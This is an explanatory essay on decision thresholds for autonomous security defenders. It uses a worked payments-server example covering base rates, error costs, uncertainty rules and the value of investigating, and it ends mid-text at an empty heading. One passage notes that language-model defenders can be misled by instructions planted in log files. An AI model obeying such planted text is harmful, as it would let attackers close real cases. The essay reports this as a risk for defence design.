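# When autonomous defenders should refrain from acting on ambiguous threat evidence

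## What an autonomous defender decides and what makes evidence ambiguous

An autonomous defender is a system that can take protective action against a suspected threat without a human ordering each action. In computer security, it may disconnect a machine from the network, block an internet address or disable a user's account. In air defence, it may launch an interceptor. *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from Georgetown University's CSET, gives a similar definition for computer security and recommends setting thresholds for authorising such systems. Thresholds matter because protective action does harm when the threat is not real, and the evidence is often unclear when the system has to decide.

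Suppose a company that processes card payments on its own servers receives an alert that an attacker may have taken over one of them. This kind of problem is common, though the figures here are invented. Attackers control one such server in 100, and the detector behind the alert flags 90% of compromised servers and 5% of healthy ones. Isolating the server, which means cutting it off from the network, shuts out an attacker but also stops the payments. If the server is healthy, isolating it costs the company $20,000. If it is compromised, failing to isolate it costs $180,000 more than isolating it would.

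In most large organisations, an alert like this goes to a security operations centre (SOC), which monitors computers and networks, investigates signs of attack and responds to them. In *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), MITRE, an American non-profit, advises these centres to write down incident categories, response steps and escalation paths in advance, in documents called playbooks. The staff usually work in three tiers: the first sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third does forensic work and hunts for intruders (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, 2026).

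Much of the case for letting software decide rests on evidence that people don't have time to sort all the alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the nine-person SOC of a supercomputing centre in Illinois, which received an average of between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, depending on the period. In February 2026 Microsoft, which sells automated defences, said that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated for lack of capacity.

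### Five options

A defender that has received the alert about the payments server can do one of five things:

- act, by isolating the server now;
- hold, leaving the server connected for the moment while the case stays open;
- investigate, for example by examining login records or the programs running on the server, and decide afterwards;
- escalate, passing the decision to a human;
- dismiss, closing the case as harmless, so that nobody looks at it again.

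All but the first count as refraining, but they have little in common except that the server stays connected. Holding preserves the option of acting later but gives any attacker more time. Investigation also takes time, but it yields information. Escalation takes up a person's attention and may bring in knowledge that the software lacks, such as that a colleague is doing maintenance on the server that night. An instruction to "be cautious" does not specify which of these a system should choose, and for some of them it is bad advice.

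Dismissal differs from the other choices because it commits the defender to a conclusion, even though it looks like the mildest option. A defender that holds on a compromised server can still recover part of the $180,000 when more evidence arrives. After a dismissal, there may be no open case to add that evidence to. Yang and colleagues recount that before the data breach at the American retailer Target, security tools raised alerts that the SOC did not heed. Leaving an alert unopened, as happens with 42% of them, has much the same effect as dismissing it, except that no one has made a judgement.

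Holding can also happen by default, without anyone weighing the value of more evidence against the harm of a longer intrusion. This happened at the Illinois centre in November 2021. An attacker got into a database server at 3:42 in the morning through an account with no password, and the first alert came two minutes later. An analyst recognised the incident and cut the server off at 7:11. In the meantime, the attacker used it to scan other machines and guess passwords.

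### From an alert to a belief

The defender can err by raising an alarm or intervening against something harmless (a false positive) or by leaving a real threat unopposed (a miss). To weigh these errors against each other, it needs a belief, meaning a probability that the threat is real given the evidence so far. Before it considers the evidence in a particular case, its belief should equal the base rate, which is the share of cases of this kind in which the threat is real. For the payments server, the base rate is 1%.

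Many people, told that a detector catches 90% of compromised servers and wrongly flags only 5% of healthy ones, conclude that a flagged server is probably compromised. Counting shows otherwise. Among 10,000 servers, 100 are compromised and 9,900 are healthy. The detector flags 90 of the compromised servers and 495 of the healthy ones, which makes 585 alerts, of which 90 are real. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses the same count in probabilities:

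P(compromised | alert) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15.4%

More than five in six such alerts are false, but an alert still raises fifteenfold the probability that the server is compromised. If the detector does not flag a server, that probability falls to about 0.1%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the alert, the odds of compromise are 1 to 99. The alert is 18 times as likely from a compromised server as from a healthy one (90% against 5%), so the odds become 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15.4%. That factor of 18, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate. If the server had instead belonged to a group with a known unrepaired flaw, where attackers controlled one server in ten, the same factor would have raised the probability to 67%. Identical alerts can therefore justify different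 responses on different machines.

Ignoring the starting probability is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion but also raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two thirds of them to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000. Because harmless events vastly outnumber intrusions, the false-alarm rate limits the system, and improving the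 detection rate barely helps.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (journal version, 2000) draws on research into industrial control rooms to argue that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. Ignoring the base rate leads people to trust every alarm, but experience with false alarms may lead them to trust none. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) argues that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

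Measurements from the Illinois centre support Axelsson. Of 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, Yang and colleagues could link 1,114, or 0.01%, to successful attacks. But the database break-in of November 2021 alone set off 1,101 alerts, so nearly all of the 1,114 seem to come from a single incident. The base rate per alert can differ enormously from the base rate per incident, and a defender has to use the one that matches its decision. If it decides about servers, a thousand alerts from one server count as a single case. The centre's alerts also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, which shows that a system can produce many false positives and still miss attacks.

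### Systems that already act on their own

The most widely documented examples are commercial containment products. Microsoft Defender, a security suite for businesses, has a function called automatic attack disruption that isolates devices and disables accounts without waiting for approval. In August 2026 Microsoft described an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which an employee had opened a malicious file. The software isolated the employee's computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert, before any analyst had acted. This isolation covers enrolled workstations and is temporary, and staff can lift it. Microsoft says another function, predictive shielding, can restrict accounts whose passwords a thief has probably obtained, before anyone has seen the accounts misused.

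Microsoft claims a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment. By this it means precision, the share of a detector's alerts that are real attacks. This is a much stronger claim than a 99% detection rate. The payments-server detector has a precision of 15.4%. To reach 99% with the same base rate and detection rate, it could flag only about one healthy server in 11,000, instead of the one in 20 it flags now. Microsoft aims for this precision by combining signals from email, accounts and devices into one incident before acting, and by testing new detectors in a mode that only records what they would have done. The company itself classifies which cases were real, so the figure depends on the accuracy of that classification. The figure is also an average, so interventions may be right much less often in the most doubtful cases.

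Precision matters less when mistakes do little harm. A router at the Illinois centre automatically blocks internet addresses associated with certain alerts, and between December 2020 and July 2022 it handled 44.9% of all alerts without human involvement. By Yang and colleagues' breakdown, roughly four in ten of those alerts had an innocent explanation. The address with the most days of blocked "attacks" belonged to a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up without documenting it. Blocking an outside scanner unnecessarily does little damage, which is presumably why nobody had minded. The same error rate would do more damage in a system that shuts down payments.

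Air and missile defence leaves less time to decide, and errors there can kill. In *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors*, Terrill (2026) reported that the company Powerus presented a drone interceptor in October 2026 that launches as soon as the system detects a threat. For missile defence, the Pentagon is seeking AI that can sort out a confusing picture and identify threats, Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*.

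Automatic action can also confuse the people it is meant to help. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a spring 2025 incident in which an employee typed a password into a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that Defender was responsible, so they mistook the growing restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

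### Three kinds of ambiguity

Evidence can leave a defender unsure for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Some evidence is weak because it would be almost as likely if nothing were wrong. Suppose an administrator's account logs in to the payments server at three in the morning, which happens in a given week on 30% of compromised servers and 20% of healthy ones. If the login is otherwise unrelated to the alert, it multiplies the odds of compromise by 1.5. That raises the probability only from 15.4% to 21.4%, even though it is easy to imagine an intruder behind such a login.

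Much of what analysts see is of this sort. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic questioned SOC practitioners for *99% False Positives* and found that they attributed most supposed false positives to "benign triggers", which are correct alarms about activity that has a legitimate explanation. One example is a warning about an outdated program that the company knowingly keeps for an old system. At the Illinois centre, benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts and failed attack attempts another 27%. The attempts came from real attackers, but someone deciding whether to isolate a server needs to know whether an attacker got in. The intruder of November 2021 had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier, raising five alerts. Those alerts look like a warning in hindsight, but at the time they were among millions about scans that led nowhere.

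A second source of doubt is not knowing how reliable the evidence is. The 15.4% estimate depends on the detector's 5% false-alarm rate, which may come from tests on other companies' networks or from before the payments software last changed. If the true rate on this network is 1%, the alert implies a 48% chance of compromise; if it is 20%, the chance is 4%. Further alerts from the same detector help little, because whatever fault produced the first may also have produced them. Checking how often the detector fires on servers known to be healthy would help more. In 1999, Axelsson raised a similar concern about the encouraging false-alarm figures of the time, because developers had been able to train their systems on data very similar to the test data. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a few had tested their systems in working SOCs.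 They list performance across different environments among the persistent gaps.

Evidence is hardest to interpret when an attacker may have planted or removed it. Even an accurate false-alarm rate only describes how a detector performs on healthy servers when nobody is trying to fool it. An attacker can deliberately fake signs of compromise so that the defence locks out the organisation's own users, which *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) treats as a distinct attack technique. If a detector learns what is normal by observing activity, an intruder can also gradually train it to accept the intrusion as normal (Axelsson, 2000).

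Defenders built on language models have a further weakness, because they read text that attackers can write. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM agents security duality* how such systems can mistake untrusted content for instructions, so a line planted in a log file might work as a command to close the case. Defenders should be equally suspicious of missing evidence. When the detector on the payments server raises no alerts, the chance of compromise normally falls to about 0.1%, but if an intruder can switch the detector off, there will be no alerts from a compromised server either.

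## The action threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

After the alert, there is a 15.4% chance that an attacker controls the payments server. Whether that justifies isolating it depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Suppose for now that the defender can only isolate the server or hold. Write p for its belief, c_FP for the cost of a false positive and c_FN for the cost of a miss. Isolating is a mistake only if the server is healthy, so its expected cost (the average over many such cases) is (1 − p) × c_FP. Holding is a mistake only if the server is compromised, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Isolating is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to:

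p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The action threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a miss. If a false positive costs $20,000 and a miss costs $180,000, the threshold is 20,000 / 200,000, or 10%. If the defender puts the probability of compromise at 15.4%, the expected cost is $16,900 for isolating the server and $27,700 for not acting, so the defender should isolate it even though it is probably healthy.

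Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold for any system that sorts cases into two classes, and gave the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Medicine already had the same rule in 1975, when the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* describes their model. Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added testing as a third option.

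Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold where it was. In terms of odds, the defender should act when the odds of compromise exceed c_FP to c_FN, here 1 to 9. Combining this with Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be. Its likelihood ratio must exceed

(c_FP × P(healthy)) / (c_FN × P(compromised))

where both probabilities are base rates. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) recommends this formula for setting alarm levels in computer security. For the payments server it gives 11, and the alert supplies 18. In the group of servers with an unrepaired flaw, where attackers control one in ten, it gives 1. Those servers sit exactly on the threshold before any alert arrives, and the slightest incriminating evidence is enough.

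Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested the formula on a public collection of network records. They weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false positive, which puts the threshold at 9.1%. With the usual 50% threshold, one of their classifiers missed 27,400 attacks. With the 9.1% threshold and recalibrated probabilities, it missed 77, while false positives rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The weighted total of errors fell by 93%, though some of that improvement may come from the recalibration, since they made both changes together. The simulated analysts chose between escalating an alert and closing it. A needless escalation wastes some of an analyst's time, but a needless isolation can stop a business, so applying the formula to containment requires a new weight for false positives.

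The derivation rests on four premises:

- the defender knows the probability that the threat is real;
- the costs of both errors fit on one scale;
- acting and holding are the only options;
- the evidence does not depend on the defender's policy.

The next section adds investigation as an option, and the one after covers attackers who adapt to the policy. The other two premises are doubtful even when the defender has only two options and nobody is trying to fool it.

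### Putting a price on both errors

The cost of a miss in the formula is how much more a miss costs than a correct intervention, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose an intruder left alone on the payments server costs the company $200,000, and isolating the server costs $20,000 in lost payments whether or not an intruder is there. Isolating a compromised server then saves $180,000, so that is the cost of a miss. Someone who assumes that a correct isolation costs nothing will enter $200,000 instead and get a threshold of 9.1% rather than 10%. The error makes little difference here, but it grows with the cost of the intervention. If isolation cost $100,000, the correct threshold would be 50%, and the same mistake would give 33%. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines in this way, and found the mistake in a widely used set of loan data. The costs listed there for refusing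 a loan depended on whether the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases.

The defender rarely needs exact costs. If it puts the probability of a real threat at 15.4%, isolating has the lower expected cost as long as a miss costs more than 5.5 times as much as a false positive. Managers therefore don't have to agree on whether a miss would cost $130,000 or $500,000 before the defender can act.

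Setting the threshold is harder when the errors do different kinds of damage, such as lost sales and customers' stolen medical records. One way to put both on a single scale is to ask people for comparisons instead of amounts. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for mistakes by language models, using language models as judges. The judges looked at four questions at a time and picked the one where a failure would have the worst consequences and the one where it would matter least. A statistical model turned thousands of these choices into a number for how bad a failure on each question would be. The researchers checked the judges against people on part of the material. A SOC could ask its staff to compare wrongful isolations and missed intrusions in the same way. But the threshold depends on how many times worse one mistake is than another, and such comparisons are better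 at ranking mistakes than at measuring that ratio.

### When a miss would be catastrophic

Suppose the payments server gave access to the company's whole network, and a miss cost $180 million instead of $180,000. The threshold would fall to about 0.011%. Even a server that the detector has not flagged has roughly a 0.1% chance of being compromised, which is above that threshold, so the defender ought to isolate all 10,000 servers. When a miss is expensive enough, the defender is justified in acting even without evidence of a compromise.

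This argument is partly right. In *Paralyzing Principle*, a critique of precautionary regulation, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. He adds in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that people tend not to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. If an attack could destroy the company, a defender would be reckless to wait until the attack was more likely than not before acting.

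A very low threshold also does little damage where a needless intervention does little harm. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulated a system that has to decide whether odd sensor readings come from an attack. When the loss was 60 units for a missed attack and only 2 for a needless escalation, escalating every alarm gave an expected loss of 0.65 units, compared with 0.61 for the best policy in the study, so working out which alarms were real brought little benefit.

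The weak point is usually the $180 million figure, because using it as the cost of every miss assumes that every missed intrusion ends in catastrophe. Most don't, so the cost of a miss should be an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If one missed intrusion in 1,000 leads to a loss of $180 million, that possibility adds $180,000 to the expected cost of a miss. This nearly halves the threshold, from 10% to 5.3%, but leaves it far above the 0.011% that results from using the full $180 million.

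Interventions can be catastrophic too. Cutting off a hospital's servers may interrupt treatment, and an interceptor fired at a suspected missile may hit an airliner. If a wrongful isolation could cost $20 million, the threshold would be back at 10% even if a miss cost $180 million. Sunstein objects to universal precaution mainly for this reason. Every option carries risks, so the principle forbids all of them, including doing nothing. The possibility of catastrophe is therefore a weak argument for either acting or holding back until someone has checked whether the alternative could also be catastrophic.

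Some advocates of precaution would refuse to trade a catastrophic risk against ordinary losses at all. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle, which show how hard it is to reconcile the principle with accepting any such trade-off. Defenders face this difficulty because every connected server carries some risk of disaster, and the company keeps its servers connected only for ordinary business. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends similar results by the philosopher Martin Peterson to cases where nobody can assign probabilities or compare the values at stake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists as an open question how plausible a threat must be to warrant precaution. The action threshold answers that question, but the quality of the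 answer depends on how accurately the defender estimates the costs of the two errors.

The formula already includes the cost of every false positive, so their number alone is no objection to it. If the defender isolates every flagged server among 10,000, it makes 495 false isolations and 90 correct ones. At the prices assumed so far, the false isolations cost $9.9 million and the correct ones save $16.2 million.

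The cost of a false isolation can rise with the number of servers isolated. Isolating one payments server shifts its work to the others. Isolating 585 at once may stop payments altogether, so that the last few isolations do far more than $20,000 of damage each. Once the average false isolation costs more than about $33,000, the company would do better to leave all the flagged servers connected. A defender that considers each server separately can therefore make a seriously wrong decision overall, even if it applies the right threshold to each one. It needs to increase the cost it assigns to a false isolation as the number of isolated servers grows.

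### Capping one error instead of pricing it

When nobody can estimate how much harm each kind of error does, a common alternative is to cap the false-positive rate and then catch as many real threats as the cap allows. The idea goes back to *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They looked for rules of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run, and gave up on establishing whether each separate hypothesis was true. They wrote that how to balance one kind of error against the other "must be left to the investigator".

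When the false-positive rate is capped, the best rule still compares the likelihood ratio of the evidence with a cut-off, but the cap determines that cut-off, regardless of the base rate and the costs of the two errors. Suppose the payments-server detector produces a score, and the scores of healthy and compromised servers follow two bell curves of equal width. The present alarm level gives 5% false positives and catches 90% of compromised servers. Under a cap of 1%, the detector would catch 73%, and under a cap of 0.1%, only 43%. Among 10,000 servers, 100 of them compromised, the 0.1% cap would mean about 10 false isolations and 57 missed intruders.

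A cap on false positives implies a judgement about the relative costs of the two errors. On this model, with attackers in control of one server in 100, the 1% cap would be the best policy for a company that loses $158,000 by missing an intruder. The 0.1% cap would be best if a miss cost only $17,000, which is less than a false isolation. A security team that chose 0.1% because it sounded responsible would be treating a miss as the less costly error without noticing. At the company's actual costs, the best cut-off gives about 1.1% false positives and catches 74% of compromised servers. A defender that can see the score should therefore hold off on isolating servers that only just set off the alarm, even though isolating every flagged server is better than isolating none.

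Caps still make sense where people can agree on how many wrongful interventions they will tolerate but not on how much harm each one does. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, gives the example of disease screening, where errors cause anxiety and pain that are hard to quantify. Huang also shows that a classifier tuned to catch, say, 95% of cases in its training data will on average catch fewer than 95% of new ones, because the tuning fits chance patterns in the training data. Huang corrects the cut-off for this bias. An organisation that relies on a cap should at least check that it holds on data that was not used for tuning.

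Capping one type of error also leaves the other unlimited. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) applied such a cap to American data on reoffending, limiting one error rate to 25%. The classifier mostly kept to the limit, but the other error rate was well above 25%. When the two groups being classified overlap a lot, no rule that must decide every case can keep both error rates low. When Rava and Gang let the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided, they could keep both error rates to 25% among the cases it decided. A person or a further test then has to deal with the rest. For a defender, the servers in those undecided cases stay connected in the meantime, so leaving a case undecided carries the same risk as holding.

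### When only a range of probabilities is known

The base rate of compromise is often a guess. Suppose the company knows only that attackers control between one in 900 and one in 43 of its payments servers. Given the same alert, the probability that the server is compromised is then between 2% and 30%. At 2%, isolating it costs $19,600 in expectation and holding costs $3,600. At 30%, isolating costs $14,000 and holding costs $54,000. Because the range includes the 10% threshold, the company can't tell which action has the lower expected cost.

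*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished uncertainty of this kind from measurable risk. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for it:

- The worst-case rule, also called maximin or minimax, chooses the option whose worst expected cost is lowest.
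- Minimax regret considers how much more each option could cost than the best choice would have cost, and picks the option for which this excess is smallest at its largest.
- The Hurwicz rule, which takes its name from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages the best and worst expected cost of each option, with a weight that expresses how pessimistic the decision-maker is.

The table applies them to the ranges 2% to 30% and 2% to 12%. In each pair, the figure for isolating the server comes first and the figure for holding second.

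| Rule | 2% to 30% | 2% to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | isolate ($19,600, $54,000) | isolate ($19,600, $21,600) |
| Minimax regret | isolate ($16,000, $40,000) | hold ($16,000, $4,000) |
| Hurwicz, half the weight on the worst case | isolate ($16,800, $28,800) | hold ($18,600, $12,600) |
| Hurwicz, a fifth of the weight on the worst case | hold ($15,120, $13,680) | hold ($18,000, $7,200) |

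For the wider range, the only planner who holds is an optimist who uses the Hurwicz rule with less than 23% of the weight on the worst case. For the narrower range, every planner holds except the worst-case planner and a Hurwicz planner who puts more than 87.5% of the weight on the worst case. With these costs, minimax regret amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with 10%.

The worst-case rule is the most likely to produce unnecessary interventions. If the defender knew nothing about the probability, so that the range ran from 0% to 100%, the rule would lead it to isolate every server regardless of the evidence, because a miss is worse than a false isolation. If a wrongful intervention were the worse error, as when an interceptor might hit an airliner, the same rule would lead it never to act, again regardless of the evidence.

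*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) examined how pessimism about an attacker's knowledge, rather than over a range of probabilities, affects an automated defender. It simulated a network of 50 machines in which some alerts were false and an attacker with ransomware won by taking over more than 80% of the machines. One defender trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw, and another trained against an attacker that saw only the machines it controlled and their neighbours. The first defender, trained on the pessimistic assumption, did worse on average, although each defender did relatively better against the kind of attacker it had trained with. The pessimistic defender spent 42% of its moves restoring machines to their original state, the action with the highest cost, compared with 33% for the other, and it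 never chose to do nothing.

Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating the attacker makes a defender overreact to false positives. Training problems probably explain part of this result, because the pessimistic defender learned early to limit its losses and stopped exploring ways to win. But the result still counts against the common assumption that a defender prepared for the worst is also prepared for milder attacks.

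In the same study, the attacker used a relative of the Hurwicz rule called the restricted Bayes/Hurwicz criterion. An attacker who doesn't know how often the network raises alerts must estimate how likely the defender is to have noticed it. Under the criterion, the attacker mixes its own estimate of what to do with two plans, one learned against a defender that does nothing and one against a defender that sees everything. Each time it notices the defender acting against a machine it controls, it relies less on its own estimate and more on the two plans. The criterion slightly helped a fully informed attacker against the defender trained on less informed opponents, but left the attacker somewhat worse off in the other three pairings. These results are weak support for using the criterion even in attack, and the experiment did not test it as a rule for deciding when to defend.

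Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent should always act on a single probability, object that all these rules use the ends of the range and ignore how plausible each part of it is. Suppose the security team, having seen the alert, thinks there is a nine in ten chance that 2% is the right figure and a one in ten chance that it is 30%. The average is 4.8%, well below the threshold, and the expected cost is $8,640 for holding and $19,040 for isolating. The worst-case rule, minimax regret and an evenly weighted Hurwicz rule would still lead the company to isolate the server. Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can even reverse the ranking of the other two. *Rational decision making in medicine* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017) makes the more general objection that, among known theories of choice, only expected utility, on which the action threshold rests, obeys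 every mathematical axiom of rationality.

If the team made up the nine-in-ten figure, the 4.8% is made up too, and another team with the same evidence might arrive at 20%. Still, people who run a network usually know something about which end of the range is more likely, and a rule that forces them to ignore it will often do worse than a rough average. The range is more useful for checking whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If the whole range is on one side of 10%, the defender can decide without knowing the exact probability. If the range extends to both sides, the company has learned which number is worth estimating more precisely.

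### Does intervening need a stronger case than refraining?

Many people feel that it is worse for a defender to wrongly shut down a healthy server than to fail to stop an intruder, even if the damage is the same. On this view, a defender should intervene only when the case for doing so is especially strong.

The threshold already accounts for the harm of stopping payments, because the $20,000 cost of a false isolation keeps it above zero. A company that demands extra caution for the same reason is counting that harm twice. A higher threshold is justified only if a false isolation causes harm that the $20,000 leaves out. For example, customers may be left unable to pay, or staff may lose patience with the defender and switch it off before a real attack. These harms belong in the cost of a false isolation, just as the harm to customers whose card numbers an intruder steals belongs in the cost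 of a miss.

Harm that a defender causes may count for more than equal harm that it allows. Multiplying the cost of a false positive by a weight accounts for this. With a weight of 2, the threshold for the payments server rises from 10% to 18.2%, so the defender should hold at 15.4%. Any weight above about 1.6 leads to the same decision, so a fairly modest moral preference is enough to change the decision in this case.

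In medicine the effect can be much larger. Researchers have rewritten the treatment threshold in terms of regret. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives a version that replaces the benefit of a needed treatment with the regret of withholding it, and the harm of a harmful treatment with the regret of giving it. Djulbegovic and colleagues report an estimate that treating suspected tuberculosis does about 36 times as much good to a patient who has the disease as harm to one who doesn't, which puts the treatment threshold at 2.7%. When the researchers who made the estimate included regret, the threshold rose to between 20% and 60%. To reach that range by weighting alone, a doctor would have to count the harm of needless treatment at 9 to 54 times its estimated size.

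Djulbegovic and colleagues think that treating people at a 2.7% probability of tuberculosis can hardly be rational, since most of them will not have the disease and the policy wastes resources. But a large benefit to a few patients can outweigh a small harm to many, so it is no objection by itself that most do not have tuberculosis. The point about wasted resources is stronger, but the ratio of 36 covered only illness and death. Including the drugs and the clinic's time in the calculation would raise the threshold without any appeal to regret.

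Regret is also an unstable basis for setting the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a study in which doctors who had lost a patient while monitoring a small aneurysm operated earlier on later patients, even when this went against the guidelines. A company that adjusted its defender this way would make it quicker to act after every breach and slower after every needless outage, even if the odds and costs had not changed.

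The case for giving extra weight to the harm from mistaken action is strongest when that harm falls on outsiders. A company that isolates its own server bears most of the harm from both errors and can weigh one against the other. The passengers of an airliner that an air-defence system might shoot down gain little from its protection, and nobody has asked whether they accept the risk. The system's owners may reasonably require a higher probability that an aircraft is hostile before the system fires than they would if they weighed all damage equally.

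A company that wants to count false isolations more heavily should choose a weight and include it in the threshold. A standing instruction to hold when in doubt works quite differently. Suppose the company gives false isolations a weight of 2, which raises the threshold to 18.2%, and the administrator's login at three in the morning raises the chance of compromise to 21.4%. The defender isolates the server because 21.4% is above the threshold. Under the standing instruction, it would leave the server connected at 21.4%, and probably at 50% too, where the expected cost is $90,000 for holding and $20,000 for isolating, even with the extra weight.

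## When waiting for more evidence is worth its cost

A defender that waits to act can use the time to look for more evidence. Whether the delay is justified depends on what the defender might learn and how much harm an attacker could do in the meantime.

Suppose the defender of the payments server can run a log query, which searches the server's records of logins and programs for traces of an intruder. The query gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the server is compromised or healthy. The server stays connected while the query runs, so if an attacker is there, the delay adds $10,000 of harm before the defender isolates the server. If the defender runs the query and follows the result, there are four possible outcomes:

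| | Query finds traces, defender isolates | Query finds nothing, defender holds |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy server | $20,000 (10% of the time) | $0 (90%) |
| Compromised server | $10,000 (90%) | $180,000 (10%) |

At the 15.4% chance of compromise that the alert implies, the expected cost is

0.846 × 0.1 × $20,000 + 0.154 × (0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $180,000) ≈ $5,800

Isolating the server at once costs $16,900 in expectation, so querying first saves about $11,100. This is the value of information, which is the expected saving from learning something before deciding, minus the cost of learning it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) added that a measure of uncertainty alone can't show what information is worth, because that also depends on the stakes. For the payments server,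 even an instant, error-free query would save only the $16,900, so no investigation can be worth more than that.

### When a finding would change nothing

More information is useful for a decision only if some possible finding would change it. For example, a flagged server from the group with the unrepaired flaw has a 67% chance of being compromised. A clean log query would lower that to 18%, still above the 10% action threshold, so the defender would isolate the server whatever the query found. Running the query first only gives an attacker more time. Analysts may still want the logs to find out how the intruder got in, but they can read them after the server is isolated.

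The same thing happens when the probability is very low. A server that the detector has not flagged has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, and an incriminating query result would raise that to about 1%. The defender would leave the server connected either way. Even if this query took no time or resources, it could only affect the decision when the chance of compromise beforehand was between 1.2% and 50%.

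*Information Systems in Management Science* says the value of information is straightforward to define but "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to apply to real situations. That is fair if the aim is an exact figure, but a defender can often do without one. It can rule out many investigations by asking whether any result would change its decision.

### Two thresholds instead of one

To find where investigating pays, write f for the share of healthy servers that the query wrongly incriminates, s for the share of compromised servers it recognises, and d for the harm that the delay adds. The expected costs of the three options are:

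- hold: p × c_FN
- isolate at once: (1 − p) × c_FP
- query and follow the result: (1 − p) × f × c_FP + p × (s × d + (1 − s) × c_FN)

Holding and querying cost the same when the odds of compromise are

(f × c_FP) / (s × (c_FN − d)) = 2,000 / 153,000

which is a probability of 1.3%. Querying and isolating at once cost the same when the odds are

((1 − f) × c_FP) / (s × d + (1 − s) × c_FN) = 18,000 / 27,000

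which is 40%. The defender should therefore hold below 1.3%, investigate between 1.3% and 40%, and isolate the server at once above 40%. Pauker and Kassirer derived this structure for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. They called the lower limit the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold.

Being able to investigate first raises the threshold for acting from 10% to 40%, even though the two errors cost the same as before. A defender still using the 10% threshold would isolate the payments server at a probability of 15.4%, when isolating has nearly three times the expected cost of querying first. Investigating saves the most at 10%, where isolating and holding each have an expected cost of $18,000 and querying first reduces it to $4,500. The saving shrinks as the probability moves away from 10% in either direction.

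Investigation can also settle what to do when nobody knows the probability well. When the company knew only that the chance of compromise was between 2% and 30%, different rules for choosing under such uncertainty led to different decisions. If it can run the log query, it doesn't need those rules, because the query is the best choice at any probability between 1.3% and 40%, which covers the whole range.

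The thresholds depend on the cost of the query, and delay affects them more than analyst time does. If the query also took $500 of an analyst's time, the thresholds would barely change, and the defender should investigate at probabilities between 1.6% and 39%. As the harm from the delay rises, the upper threshold falls, reaching 15.4% when the harm is $90,000. Above that probability, the defender should isolate the payments server without running the query.

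All of this assumes the query and the detector make unrelated mistakes. If an unusual backup job set off the alert and the query finds traces of the same job, the second finding adds nothing to the first. A defender that counted it as new evidence would raise its belief from 15.4% to 62% without good reason.

### Evidence that keeps arriving

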